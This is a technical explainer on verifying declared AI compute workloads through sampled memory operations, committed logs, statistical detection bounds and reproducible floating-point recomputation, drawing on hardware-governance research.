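Recomputing 32 entries leaves the rest of Y untested, which is about 8.4 million entries if X has 512 rows. Freivalds' test checks all of them without repeating the multiplication. The verifier picks a random column r of zeros and ones and compares X(Wr) with Yr.

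If Y is correct, the two results are equal for every r. If even one entry is wrong, they are equal with probability at most 1/2. To see why, let D = XW − Y and suppose that the entry Dᵢⱼ is not zero. The results can agree in row i only if

Σₖ Dᵢₖ rₖ = 0

If every random digit except rⱼ is held fixed, switching rⱼ from 0 to 1 changes the sum by Dᵢⱼ. Since Dᵢⱼ is nonzero, at most one of the two choices makes the sum zero, so a single round misses the error with probability at most 1/2. The chance that t independent rounds all miss it is at most 2⁻ᵗ, which is below one in a million for t = 20.

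The test saves computation by multiplying matrices by single columns. The full product takes 275 billion operations, while one round of the test takes about 570 million and 20 rounds take about 11 billion, or 4% of the full product. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but accelerators round their results, so a verifier would need to tolerate small differences and could miss small errors.

Freivalds' test also needs all of Y, which the chiplet does not supply. The prover would have to provide Y from its own records or regenerate it. The test would show that this Y is the product of X and W, and comparing the sampled 64 bytes with the matching part of Y would check that part against the chip's actual memory traffic.

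### Declaring the compute graph

All these checks require a log that describes each operation precisely enough to repeat it. Petrie and Aarne propose to build the declared compute graph from "atomic" operations on blocks of memory, such as a matrix multiplication or a data transfer. Developers could describe these in general-purpose code or choose them from a library of predefined operations. Petrie and Aarne think this library could be fairly small, since accelerators are specialised. Google's TPUs, for instance, mainly support tensor operations, ordinary arithmetic and a few functions such as exponentials.

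With a static declaration, made in advance, the verifier can hold the prover's commitment before the first kernel runs, and the guarantee processor can check the plan against the rules before allowing it to start. But no general procedure can predict how every program will behave, and Petrie and Aarne are unsure how much this theoretical limit would matter for AI workloads. A dynamic declaration avoids this limit by recording only the operations the accelerator performed, but the prover then commits to the log only during or after the work.

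Petrie and Aarne consider dynamic logging with automated checks the most valuable of their options, though it needs substantial research first. They estimate that creating a description language and a checking system would take about 20 person-years, and that building tools to translate existing kernels into the language would take about four more.

The size of the log is less certain. They estimate 10 kilobytes per second for each accelerator, which adds up to 1 gigabyte per second for 100,000 accelerators and 10 gigabytes per second for a million. They consider this too much data for every guarantee processor to keep its own copy of the graph. Spot checks don't require these copies, because the prover can keep the log on ordinary disks and the verifier needs only the root and the opened entries. At 1 gigabyte per second, three months of logs would take up 7.8 petabytes.

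Petrie and Aarne give no measurements to support the underlying rate of 10 kernels per second. The rate looks low even for kernels much larger than the one in the first example. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ BF16 operations per second, so a chip running 10 kernels per second at full speed would need about 10¹⁴ operations in each kernel.

| Rows in X (W is 16,384 by 16,384) | Operations per kernel | Kernels per second at full speed | Log for 100,000 accelerators |
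|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 2.7 × 10¹¹ | about 3,600 | about 360 GB/s |
| 16,384 | 8.8 × 10¹² | about 110 | about 11 GB/s |

These are calculated upper limits for chips that run only this one multiplication. Real workloads run below full speed, but they also contain many smaller kernels. A rate of 10 entries per second is more plausible if one entry can cover a whole sequence of kernels. Nvidia's CUDA graphs already let software launch such a sequence as a unit, and training repeats nearly the same sequence at every step. Petrie and Aarne's research plan begins with measurements on typical workloads, which would show whether this rate is realistic.

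### Matching transfers between chips

Large models run on many accelerators at once, so some of a kernel's inputs may come from another chip. In one of two checks that Petrie and Aarne suggest for these transfers, the guarantee processor at the sending end attaches an authentication code, and the one at the receiving end verifies it. Each sender would share one key with all its recipients, because AI workloads often send the same data to many chips. A compromised recipient could then forge the sender's messages, so Petrie and Aarne propose that the sender occasionally sign a hash of its past traffic with a private key.

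The second method compares the records of what each chip held in memory. It fits memory sampling well, but the sending and receiving chips cannot be sampled independently. If each device picked one operation in 47 million, the chance of both picking a given transfer would be about 1 in 2 × 10¹⁵. The verifier could instead take a sampled write on the receiving chip, require the prover to open the matching entry in the sending chip's log, and recompute the value from there.

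### Finding the right entry

The sampled time and address should identify one log entry, but both are less precise than they seem. The server's main processor places kernels in a queue and continues without waiting for them, so the software may record when it requested a kernel rather than when the kernel ran. Several kernels may also run at the same time, and the accelerator can keep a result in its cache and write it to HBM after the next kernel has started.

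Software constantly reuses memory, so a small timing error can point to the wrong data. At 3,600 kernels per second, a clock error of one millisecond would span three or four kernels. The verifier could allow for this by considering every value that the log assigns to the address within a short window, but this requires more recomputation, and a wider window makes a false log more likely to match. Petrie and Aarne note that a developer could avoid asynchronous operations that are hard to check, but this would reduce efficiency. They also warn that a result would be difficult to verify if it depended on hidden state inside the accelerator.

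Different training programs store a model's weights in different regions of memory, so a sampled address does not by itself show whether the data there are weights. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) raises this problem for memory snapshots and suggests two solutions. The first is to log the claimed regions along with the compiled code that ran on the chip, so that an auditor can match that code to the developer's source code and work out how it allocated memory. The second, stricter solution is to let the chip run only code that a server trusted by the verifier has checked and signed. For sampled operations, the log would have to record every allocation and release of memory as well as the kernels, and the prover would have to commit to those records too. Even then, the label "weights" on a region would still be the prover's claim about what the region was for.

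### Keeping the prover's secrets

In the example, the opening for each check reveals 32 columns of W, or 1/512 of the matrix. If each sample were equally likely to fall anywhere in the matrix, a verifier could reconstruct all of it from about 3,500 openings on average. The prover therefore could not send its openings straight to the verifier.

Running the check on the device would keep the data where it already is. A thousand checks per second would take about a billion arithmetic operations, which is little for a modern processor. They would also need more than a gigabyte of authenticated inputs, most of them from other memory stacks. The device would also have to turn its results into something the verifier could use. Petrie and colleagues point out that this kind of privacy requires an automatic way to get from detailed receipts to the general claim the verifier cares about. They suggest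 that an AI agent might one day represent the verifier and report only its main conclusion.

The data could also be checked at a neutral site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that the operator give its full training transcript to a mutually trusted data centre, which could re-run parts of it to verify practically every property of the run, including the model's architecture and its data. This requires more trust than on-device checks, because the operator's most valuable information leaves its building. For secrets that lose value over time, Petrie and Aarne suggest giving regulators the logs only after a set delay. They also consider keeping the logs on site, like an aircraft's flight recorder, unless an incident makes them necessary.

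Zero-knowledge proofs would let the prover keep its data secret, but they are slow. Chantasantitam and colleagues cite a system that took about 15 minutes to verify a single training iteration of VGG11, an image-recognition network that is small by current standards. Sampling would reduce the task to about a million multiplications and additions per check. The prover would also have to prove that the 1.08 MB of inputs matched their commitments, which could take far more computation than the arithmetic if the commitments used standard hash functions.

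## How much can be inferred from samples that all match?

An H100 at full bandwidth performs about 47 billion memory operations per second, and a verifier can check only a tiny share of them. Even if every checked operation matches the log, the verifier still has to work out how wrong the rest of the log could be. The calculations below assume that a true log entry always passes its check, although real checks can raise false alarms, for instance when two correct calculations round differently.

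### The chance of missing every false entry

Let f be the false fraction, the share of memory operations on which the log is wrong. An operation picked at random then matches the log with probability 1 − f. If the verifier picks n operations independently, the probability that they all match is (1 − f)ⁿ, because the probabilities of independent events multiply. The detection probability, the chance that at least one sample exposes the false log, is therefore

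P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

To find how many samples give a 95% chance of detection, set (1 − f)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and take logarithms:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − f) ≈ 3/f

The approximation holds for small f, since ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − f) is close to −f.

| False fraction | Samples for 95% detection | Samples for 99% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
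| One in a million | about 3 million | about 4.6 million |
| One in a billion | about 3 billion | about 4.6 billion |

The formula does not include the total number of operations, so 299 samples are as good for three months of work in a whole data centre as for one chip's work in an afternoon, as long as every operation has the same chance of selection. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% takes only about 50% more samples, but detecting a false fraction one-tenth the size takes about ten times as many.

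Nobody has tested the formula on memory traffic, but *SciCheck* (2026) tested it on training runs. In that scheme, a verifier cuts a claimed run into segments and repeats ten chosen at random. The researchers fabricated runs in which a known share of the segments had never been computed. When a tenth of the segments were false, the formula predicted that at most 35% of the runs would pass, and 31–49% did. When three-tenths were false, the predicted limit was 3%, and 2–4% passed. When half were false, the predicted limit was 0.1%, and none passed.

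The highest pass rate came from one type of image-recognition network, where 22 of 45 fabricated runs passed. In 21 of those 22, none of the ten draws landed on a false segment. That should happen in about 30% of runs, but it happened in 47%. If the runs were independent, chance would produce a share that high in only 1–2% of such experiments. However, the researchers tried several networks and several degrees of fabrication, so one outlier is not very surprising.

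### What a clean result rules out

After n matches and no mismatch, the verifier can turn the formula around and ask which false fractions would have made this result unlikely. The largest f that still had a 5% chance of producing n matches in a row is

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If n random samples all match, the 95% upper bound on the false fraction is about 3/n. That bound is 1% after 299 matches and one in a million after 3 million. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

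Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it when a drug trial finds no cases of a side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples of more than 30 and warns against concluding from "zero events detected" that a treatment is harmless. It also advises asking how thoroughly the trial looked for side effects, a question that applies to memory checks too.

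### One chip over one day

Suppose, for illustration, that the chiplet samples one operation in a billion. On a chip running at full bandwidth, it would record about 47 operations per second, or 4.05 million per day. If all of a day's samples match, the 95% upper bound on the fraction of operations that are false is 7.4 in ten million.

A log that was wrong on one operation in a million would contain about 4 billion false operations that day. The sample would include four of them on average, and the chance of catching at least one would be 98%. If only one operation that day were false, the chance of sampling it would be one in a billion.

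*ReplayAudit* (2026), a method for auditing the training of a model by an outside provider, has a version of the formula that suits this kind of sampling. If each unit enters the sample with probability p, and k units would fail the check, then

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p at one in a billion, the probability of detection reaches 95% when k is about 3 billion. That is 192 gigabytes of traffic, which the chip moves in 64 milliseconds. The length of the audit does not change this threshold. Three months of clean samples lower the upper bound on the false fraction to about 8 in a billion, but about 3 billion false operations could still have escaped notice.

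This is a strict test of the claim about the disputed data centre. A secret training run would occupy thousands of chips for months, and if the log misdescribed even a small part of that traffic, the samples would almost certainly expose it. But a single false entry for a kernel the size of the first example, which made 655,360 memory operations, would have only a 0.07% chance of being sampled. Whether so small a change could matter depends on what it does, which the formula doesn't account for.

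The amount of data the verifier can handle also limits the sampling rate. If every check needed the 1.08 MB of inputs in the earlier example, making 4.05 million checks per chip per day would require 4.4 terabytes per chip each day, or about 440 petabytes for a building of 100,000 chips. The verifier could avoid most of this by spreading 4.05 million daily checks over the whole building, about 40 per chip. It would still have a 98% chance of exposing a log that was wrong on one in a million of the building's operations, which together make as much traffic as one chip does in a tenth of a day.

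### Checks that miss a false entry

A sample can land on a false entry and still match, as a block of zeros often would. Let q be the sensitivity of the check, the probability that it fails when the sampled entry is false. Each sample then exposes the log with probability fq, and the formula becomes

P = 1 − (1 − fq)ⁿ

The number of samples needed for 95% detection rises to 3/(fq), and the upper bound on f after n matches rises to 3/(nq). If q is 50%, the chance of detection in the one-day example falls from 98% to 87%, and the verifier needs two days of samples to get back to 98%.

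Vets have the same problem when an imperfect test misses an infected animal, and the sample-size formulas in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* allow for it. *ReplayAudit* deals with it by including in k only the steps that the audit would reject, and it uses a separate symbol for the chance of drawing an altered step, whether or not the audit would reject it. *SciCheck* had one such miss, in the remaining one of the 22 runs that passed. The verifier drew a segment affected by the fabrication, but training had stopped partway through that segment, so some of the work in it was real.

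Multiplying f by q assumes that the check misses false entries at random. Suppose a check always catches one kind of false entry and never catches another, and the verifier faces only one kind, equally likely to be either. The verifier then has a 50% chance of detecting nothing, however many samples it takes. The formula would wrongly give a detection probability near 100% for enough samples, because it uses the average sensitivity of 50%.

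Measuring q requires running the check on logs known to be false. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes how to do this for a monitor that measures a chip's electricity supply. The verifier runs permitted and prohibited work on its own chips, including prohibited work disguised in the ways it anticipates, and trains a classifier on the measurements. One such classifier distinguished training from serving and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on model families absent from its training data. That accuracy applies to the kinds of work tested, and sensitivity to a kind the verifier did not anticipate could be much lower. No one has measured q for sampled HBM operations.

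### Samples taken in bunches

The chiplet might record short bursts of consecutive operations instead of single ones. Neighbouring results often share a row of X or some columns of W, so the verifier could recompute them together with less work. However, the operations in a burst are not independent. If the log is wrong about one, it is probably wrong about others too, so if the first hundred match, checking the next hundred adds little evidence.

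Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation ρ, which is 0 if operations in the same window are no more alike than operations in different windows, and 1 if they are all true or all false together. For w windows of m operations each, the number of independent samples that would be worth as much is roughly

n_eff = wm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 1,000 windows of 1,000 operations and a correlation of 0.5, the million samples are worth

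1,000,000 / (1 + 999 × 0.5) ≈ 2,000

An example shows why the million samples are equivalent to only about 2,000 independent ones. Suppose the log is wrong on 0.1% of all operations, and the errors are confined to windows in which half the operations are logged falsely. Only 0.2% of windows then contain errors. Checking 1,000 operations in one of those windows is almost certain to expose a false one, but the verifier samples only 1,000 windows. Its probability of detection is therefore 1 − 0.998^1000, or 86%, the same as with 2,000 independent samples. A million independent samples would have made detection practically certain. Other error patterns with the same correlation give somewhat different numbers, because the formula for n_eff was designed for estimating averages.

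Surveys of animal disease routinely make this correction. The *Epidemiological study on foot-and-mouth disease in small ruminants* in Kenya assumed a correlation of 0.1 and doubled its sample from 323 herds to 646. The same caution applies to monitoring a chip over time. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) cuts 24-hour power records into five-minute windows and notes that the windows of one run are not independent, because the run keeps the same rhythm and background all day. The study therefore measured how long it took to flag whole runs, instead of multiplying the windows' detection rates. In one result, it flagged 68% of runs within an hour, 95% within three hours and all within six.

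The original formula still holds even if false operations come in bunches. It requires only that the *draws* be independent, so a chiplet that makes a fresh random choice for each operation avoids the problem.

### Choosing chips before operations

Samples also lose value if the verifier picks some chips first and then checks operations only on those. Suppose a share c of the chips have false logs, and on those chips the false fraction is g. If the verifier picks s chips and checks m operations on each, its detection probability is

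P = 1 − [1 − c(1 − (1 − gq)ᵐ)]ˢ

The inner part, 1 − (1 − gq)ᵐ, is the chance of exposing an affected chip once the verifier has picked it. As m grows, this approaches 1 and the whole expression approaches 1 − (1 − c)ˢ. Once it is close to that limit, the verifier can improve the chance of detection only by sampling more chips.

Suppose 100 of 100,000 chips have logs that are wrong on 1% of operations. If the verifier spread 4.05 million infallible checks over every chip, it would hit about 40 false operations on average, so it would almost certainly find at least one. If it made the same number of checks on 100 randomly chosen chips, it would have only a 9.5% chance of including an affected chip. It would need to choose 2,995 chips to raise that chance to 95%. Planners of animal health surveys face the same trade-off when they choose villages and then animals within them. *A meta-analysis-guided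 sampling plan*, which covers India, calculates the numbers of villages and animals together.

A verifier can read signed samples from every chip but can physically inspect only some of the chips. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* calculates how many inspections it would take to catch a large training run. In Shavit's snapshot scheme, inspectors would examine the snapshots saved by the chips they select and look for signs of tampering.

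The calculation begins with the number of chips the run needs. A run of H arithmetic operations, on chips that each perform a operations per day for T days, needs at least H/(aT) chips. If the prover owns C chips, an inspector who picks one at random has a chance of H/(aTC) of finding one that took part. The chip must also have saved a snapshot. With r snapshots per day on average and Tₘ days between rounds of inspection, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−rTₘ). The probability that a single inspection produces evidence is the product

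u = H/(aTC) × (1 − e^(−rTₘ))

To catch the run with probability p, the inspectors must examine at least

s = ln(1 − p)/ln(1 − u) × Tₘ/T

chips in each round. This is the same formula as for memory operations, with u in place of f, and the last factor divides the work among the rounds that take place during the run. Shavit assumed one snapshot every ten days and monthly rounds, so a participating chip would have a 95% chance of holding a snapshot. For a 90% chance of catching the run, the results include:

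| Training run | H100s needed to finish in a year | Inspections per year if the prover owns 100,000 chips | If it owns 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 10 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| PaLM | 82 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| Chinchilla-280B (projected) | 314 | 771 | 77,200 |
| Chinchilla-1T (projected) | 4,030 | 60 | 6,020 |

Larger runs are much easier to catch because they use a larger share of existing chips. For a run of a given size, the number of inspections needed grows in proportion to the number of chips in existence. It also grows as chips get faster, because the run then needs fewer of them. Shavit estimated that with 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100, catching a run the size of Chinchilla-280B would take about 232,000 inspections per year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips per year, that would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International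 Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

The guarantee covers only runs of at least twice the legal threshold, because a snapshot taken before a run crosses the threshold is not evidence of a violation. Shavit found that spreading a run over 100 times as long, on correspondingly fewer chips, would lower the detection probability by less than 5%, because each chip would face more rounds of inspection.

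Memory sampling would make the inner stage of such a scheme nearly certain, because a chip would produce 4 million records per day instead of one snapshot every ten days. It would not replace the inspections. If the prover had tampered with 1,000 of 100,000 chiplets, inspectors who always recognised tampering would need to examine 299 chiplets to have a 95% chance of finding at least one that had been tampered with.

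### The precedent in file storage

Random spot checks have a well-developed theory in cloud storage. *Provable Data Possession at Untrusted Stores* (Ateniese, Burns et al., 2007) introduced a way for a customer to check that a server still holds a file without downloading it. The customer splits the file into blocks, computes a cryptographic tag for each, and stores the blocks and tags on the server. Later, the customer requests a check of some random blocks, and the server combines those blocks and their tags into one short proof.

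*Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession* calculates that if a server has damaged 1% of a file with 10,000 blocks, checking 460 randomly chosen blocks gives the customer a better than 99% chance of noticing. This chance is slightly higher than the formula for independent samples gives, because the customer never picks the same block twice. The difference is negligible for memory traffic, where there are 47 billion operations per second to choose from.

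The same 460 checks have only a 4.6% chance of finding a single damaged block. Ateniese and colleagues therefore add redundant blocks with an error-correcting code, so the customer can rebuild the file if only a few blocks are missing. Anyone who wants to destroy data must then damage many blocks, which the spot checks are likely to detect. With settings the researchers consider reasonable, this lowers the chance of undetected loss from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 billion.

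A workload has no equivalent of this repair. For a customer who wants a file back, restoring a damaged block is as good as catching the damage, but a verifier wants to know what the chips did, and redundancy in the log can't undo a computation. The customer also prepared the file and so knows the correct blocks, whereas a memory check compares the chip's traffic with a log that the prover wrote.

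*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) applies the storage method to training and serving models. It divides the computation into blocks and lets a client repeat some of them. If 100 of 1,000 blocks are false and the client checks ten, it has about a 65% chance of finding at least one false block, so the log still has about a 35% chance of passing. A memory sampler would make ten checks in about a fifth of a second.

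### Why the selection must stay secret

All these formulas assume that the prover cannot tell which operations the verifier will check. Otherwise, even a million samples could all match while most of the log was false.

If the evidence stays available, the verifier can choose what to check after the prover has committed to its records. *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (2026) proposes a network in which strangers run AI models for one another. The network decides whether to audit each job by hashing the job's receipt together with a public random number, which appears only after the deadline for logging the job. Anyone can repeat the calculation, so the operator cannot secretly exempt a favoured worker from audits.

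The chiplet has to choose which memory operations to sample as they pass, so it must keep its choices secret until the prover has committed to the log. It could derive the choices from a secret seed that it commits to in advance. After the prover commits to the log, the chiplet could reveal the seed, and the verifier could check that the chiplet chose its samples using that seed.

Petrie and Aarne's proposed network scheme also relies on a secret seed, which two devices share privately when they open a connection. The seed determines how many blocks the sender skips before the next one that gets a real authentication code. Each gap is chosen at random between 0 and 2N, so about one block in N is protected. The remaining blocks carry dummy codes, which an observer without the key cannot distinguish from real ones. The receiving device checks only a random portion of the real codes, which saves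 work and prevents an attacker from using a spare device to find out whether a particular change would be noticed. To prevent the same kind of testing, a device that finds a discrepancy would respond partly at random.

The probabilities of the two random choices multiply. If one block in 100 had a real code and the receiver checked one in ten of those, each altered block would have a one in 1,000 chance of discovery, and about 3,000 blocks would have to be altered for a 95% chance of discovering at least one. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that partial authentication makes the security of guarantees "much more difficult to reason about and make robust". A single altered message might change an instruction or a running total on which later checks depend, and a high chance of catching one of many altered blocks does not protect that message. They suggest always authenticating the most important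 messages, such as those that report operation counts or the compute graph.

A memory sampler could use this idea. In the disputed data centre, it could record every write to the region listed in the log as holding the model's weights, because a chatbot service should make almost no writes there after loading the model. It would still check the remaining traffic at random.

Missing answers can bias a sample as badly as predictable draws. Suppose the prover opens log entries for 99% of the samples, all of which match, and reports that a disk failure destroyed the rest. The missing 1% could all be false, so the verifier cannot put the upper bound on the share of false entries below about 1%, even with 4 million matches. In *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join*, a job with a missing receipt goes to a dispute process instead of being treated as if it had not been sampled. A verifier of memory samples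 would need a similar rule that still allows for real disk failures.

### Detection probability and trust in the prover

A detection probability of 98% means that a certain kind of false log would fail the check 98 times in 100, not that a prover who passes is 98% likely to be honest. Veterinary researchers distinguish between these two probabilities. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* lists one group of methods for choosing a sample that would probably find a disease if it were present, and another for reaching a desired probability that a country is free of it. The second probability also depends on how likely the disease was before sampling.

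Suppose the government thinks it equally likely that the log is true and that it is wrong on one operation in a million. Out of 1,000 such logs, 500 would be true, and all of those would pass the one-day check. Of the 500 false logs, about 9 would pass by luck. If the log passes, the probability that it is false therefore falls from 50% to about 9 in 509, or about 2%. If the government had started out 90% sure that the log was false, the same result would lower that probability to about 14%.

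The starting probability may depend on the checks. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a draft design for verification between rival states, builds on a cryptographic model by Aumann and Lindell. In that model, a cheater is deterred when the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain. The verifier needs to catch the cheater only once. A state that expects a 98% chance of exposure therefore has less reason to falsify its log, provided that it cannot pass off a mismatch as a malfunction.

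The calculation also depends on how many log entries the government suspects are false, and when they occurred. If it suspects that the log is wrong on only one operation in 100 million, a day's sample would miss every false entry 96% of the time, so a day of matching samples would lower a 50% suspicion only to 49%. If the false entries continued at that rate for three months, matching samples throughout would lower the suspicion to about 2.5%. If the false entries all occurred on the first day, samples from later days would not lower it any further.

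## When does a numerical mismatch mean a false claim?

An honest prover and a careful verifier can multiply the same matrices and get results that differ in the last digits, so even a true log entry can fail its check. The verifier needs a way to tell rounding differences from false entries.

Many samples involve no arithmetic, so rounding does not affect them. In the disputed data centre, a read from the weight matrix W should return exactly the bits the prover committed to. The verifier should require an exact match for these reads, because one training step changes most weights only slightly, and a tolerance wide enough for rounding could hide the change. Rounding does affect calculated values, such as those in a write to Y.

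### Why the order of addition matters

AI chips mostly use floating-point formats, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give an example in FP16, a two-byte format whose largest number is 65,504. Near that size, neighbouring FP16 numbers are 32 apart. Take a = 65,504, b = −65,504 and c = 1:

(a + b) + c = 0 + 1 = 1

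a + (b + c) = 65,504 − 65,504 = 0

In the second line, b + c should be −65,503, but FP16 can't represent that number and rounds it to −65,504, so the 1 is lost. The same thing happens on real hardware. When Badash and colleagues multiplied two lists of four numbers whose exact product is 0.002, Nvidia's A100 gave 0.0020 and its L40S gave 0. Sums in AI work seldom cancel so completely, and the order of addition usually affects only the last digits.

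Each entry of Y in the earlier example is a sum of 16,384 products, which the accelerator adds in groups. The order of addition depends partly on the chip. On an A100, a tensor core (the unit that multiplies small matrices) adds eight BF16 products to a running total at each step, and other generations group them differently. The rest depends on the kernel, which may add all 16,384 products in sequence, or split them into stretches, sum each one separately and then combine the partial sums.

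Software libraries choose a kernel partly by the shape of the matrices, which depends on the batch size (the number of requests a server processes together). Changing the batch size can therefore change the last digits of one user's result, even though the content of the other requests does not affect that result.

### How far results repeat

Most of these differences repeat exactly, even though they look like random noise. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) ran language models on rented Nvidia GPUs with two common programs, vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, without turning on any reproducibility settings. The prompts were typically 10,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). Repeated runs matched bit for bit as long as the chip model, software versions, number format, batch size and division of the model among chips stayed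 the same. An earlier post by Cankaya, *How a bug of AI hardware may become a feature*, reported the same result for nearly all of the dozens of setups tested.

The exception was a kernel for models whose weights are compressed to integers. It uses atomic adds, which let groups of threads add to a shared total in whatever order they finish, so the rounding changes from run to run. With a different kernel, the same model gave identical results every time.

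Some hardware and software changes altered the results, but the differences were repeatable. Cankaya ran one model ten times on each of seven GPU products and found no variation between runs on the same product. Results also matched across the three products from Nvidia's Hopper generation, and across two versions of the A100. The A40 did not match the A100, although both belong to the Ampere generation, so the verifier needs to know the exact chip. Updating CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, from version 11.8 to 12.1 shifted intermediate results by 1–5%, while updating from 12.8 to 12.9 changed nothing.

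The verifier may not need the same chip to reproduce a result. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the GPU's rounding on an ordinary processor. For the feed-forward blocks of a small language model, which consist mainly of matrix multiplications, the program's outputs matched those of four GPU types bit for bit at most input lengths. But on an H100 with a 100-token input, 38% of one layer's outputs differed because Nvidia's library used a proprietary kernel that the program did not model. Badash and colleagues also used an ordinary processor to reproduce exactly the products of 4,096 by 4,096 matrices computed on three generations of Nvidia GPU.

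A log that supports exact recomputation would have to record the chip model, the exact weights, how the model is split across chips, the software and kernel versions, and the batch size at each step. Only the batch size changes often while a model is serving users, and recording it adds one number per step to the log.

An exact comparison could fail for an honest claim if the claim omits which kernel was used. On an L40 with a 256-token input, two correct kernels disagreed on 37% of the outputs of one matrix multiplication, typically by one or two units in the last place. If such disagreements were independent, a sampled block of 32 numbers would match completely only about once in three million times, so a verifier who used the wrong kernel would reject almost every honest sample.

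Cankaya tested only inference, which means running a finished model. Training also combines results from many chips and has a backward pass, which works out how to change the weights. Both steps can use atomic adds.

### What it costs to fix the order

A prover could also use kernels that add in the same order whatever the batch size. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab published such kernels and got identical outputs from 1,000 runs of an 8-billion-parameter model. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), these kernels reduced throughput by about 61.5%, and SGLang, another program for serving models, later cut the loss to about 34%. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports a loss of about 20% for matrix multiplication alone.

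*CoRun* (2026) avoids the special kernels by keeping the ordinary ones and controlling the shape of each batch, which gave 15–324% more throughput than the fixed-order approach. The existing modes also don't prevent every mismatch. *Vosti* (2026) reports mismatches in both vLLM's batch-invariant mode and SGLang's deterministic mode when the server changed how it divided long prompts or reused earlier work.

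Making training reproducible can also slow it down. *DASH* (2026) reports that deterministic mode can lower the throughput of the backward pass of attention, the part of a model that relates tokens to one another, by up to 37.9%. Its methods made the deterministic version up to 1.28 times as fast. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a training run that anyone can reproduce bit for bit. On one server, its kernels achieved 3.3% of the hardware's peak speed, about a tenth of what ordinary kernels achieve. On six servers, the run was still about five times slower than ordinary training.

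DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, nevertheless made the training system for its V4 model deterministic from end to end and claims the overhead was minimal. Performance losses elsewhere are far above the 1–2% that Petrie and Aarne thought developers would accept, but if DeepSeek's claim is right, those losses are due more to unfinished engineering than to a basic limit.

### Recording the rounding

Another approach lets the two chips add in different orders and removes the effects afterwards. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) proposes this for a client who pays someone else to train a model. Optimistic verification accepts a result unless an auditor challenges it, which the auditor does here by repeating the training. The trainer and the auditor both calculate in 64-bit numbers and round to 32 bits after each step, which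 removes most differences between their chips' results.

Rounding fails to make two results match when they fall on either side of a rounding boundary. If both sides round to whole numbers, and the trainer has 2.4999 while the auditor has 2.5001, they get 2 and 3. To prevent this, the trainer records that it rounded down, and the auditor rounds down too. But if the trainer has 2.0001 and the auditor has 1.9999, both would round to 2 anyway, and copying "down" would give the auditor 1. The trainer should therefore record the direction only when its value is far enough from the rounded one. In practice, a threshold just over a quarter of the gap between neighbouring 32-bit numbers was sufficient.

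With this method, three types of GPU produced exactly the same weights for an image model with 23 million parameters and a language model with 117 million. An earlier scheme that compared stored weights at every step would have needed over 140 times as much storage. But Badash and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, later wrote that the rounding decisions still take a lot of storage. The method also needs 64-bit arithmetic, which is much slower on AI chips than the 16-bit formats that large models use.

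### Accepting a tolerance

The verifier could instead accept any result that is close enough. Yao, Su and colleagues (2025), in *TAO*, set separate limits for each operation in a model. One limit comes from the mathematics of rounding. If a chip adds n numbers one after another, then

|computed sum − exact sum| ≤ γ Σ|xᵢ|, where γ = (n − 1)u / (1 − (n − 1)u)

Here u is the largest relative error from a single rounding, or 2⁻²⁴ for 32-bit numbers. For n = 16,384, γ is about 0.001, so the error could reach 0.1% of the sum of the absolute values. If the rounding errors are independent and average zero, a limit of about 4u√(n − 1) holds with at least 99.93% confidence. For the same n, this limit is 0.003%, which is 32 times tighter.

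Real differences are smaller still, so Yao and colleagues ran 50 inputs through each model on four types of GPU, recorded how much each operation's results varied, and set limits at three times the largest variation they found. For language models, the measured errors were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical limits. The measured limits apply to an operation's whole output, so a memory check would need new measurements for blocks of 32 numbers.

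*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) checks a language model by the 128 largest activations in its final hidden state, just before it chooses a token. A floating-point number consists of an exponent, which gives its rough size, and a mantissa, which gives its digits. For BF16, the check fails if more than 90 of the exponents differ. It also fails if the mantissas of the numbers with matching exponents differ by more than 10 units on average or have a median difference above 8. Honest runs across different chips and attention kernels produced at most 28 mismatched exponents, an average mantissa difference of 6.3 and a median difference of 4. Wrong models, altered prompts and undeclared 16-bit arithmetic all failed the check.

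| Method | Errors in its tests | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Exact recomputation (Cankaya) | No mismatches with fixed settings and no atomic adds | Recording the settings; an estimated 3 to 275 processors for a daily audit, and at least ten times that to imitate GPU rounding |
| Recorded rounding (Srivastava and colleagues) | Exact agreement for two models on three GPU types | 64-bit arithmetic and a log of rounding directions |
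| Limits for each operation (Yao and colleagues) | No false alarms on 1,000 honest inputs; none of 1,250 attempts per model to change the answer within the measured limits succeeded | 0.3% slower running; resolving a dispute takes 0.39–1.24 times the computation of one run |
| Largest activations (Ong and colleagues) | No false alarms or misses on thousands of outputs | 258 bytes per 32 tokens; checking is up to 100 times faster than generation |

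The clean test results are weaker evidence than they look. By the rule of three, 1,000 honest inputs without a false alarm put the 95% upper bound on the false-alarm rate at 0.3%. Lowering that bound to one in a million would take 3 million such inputs.

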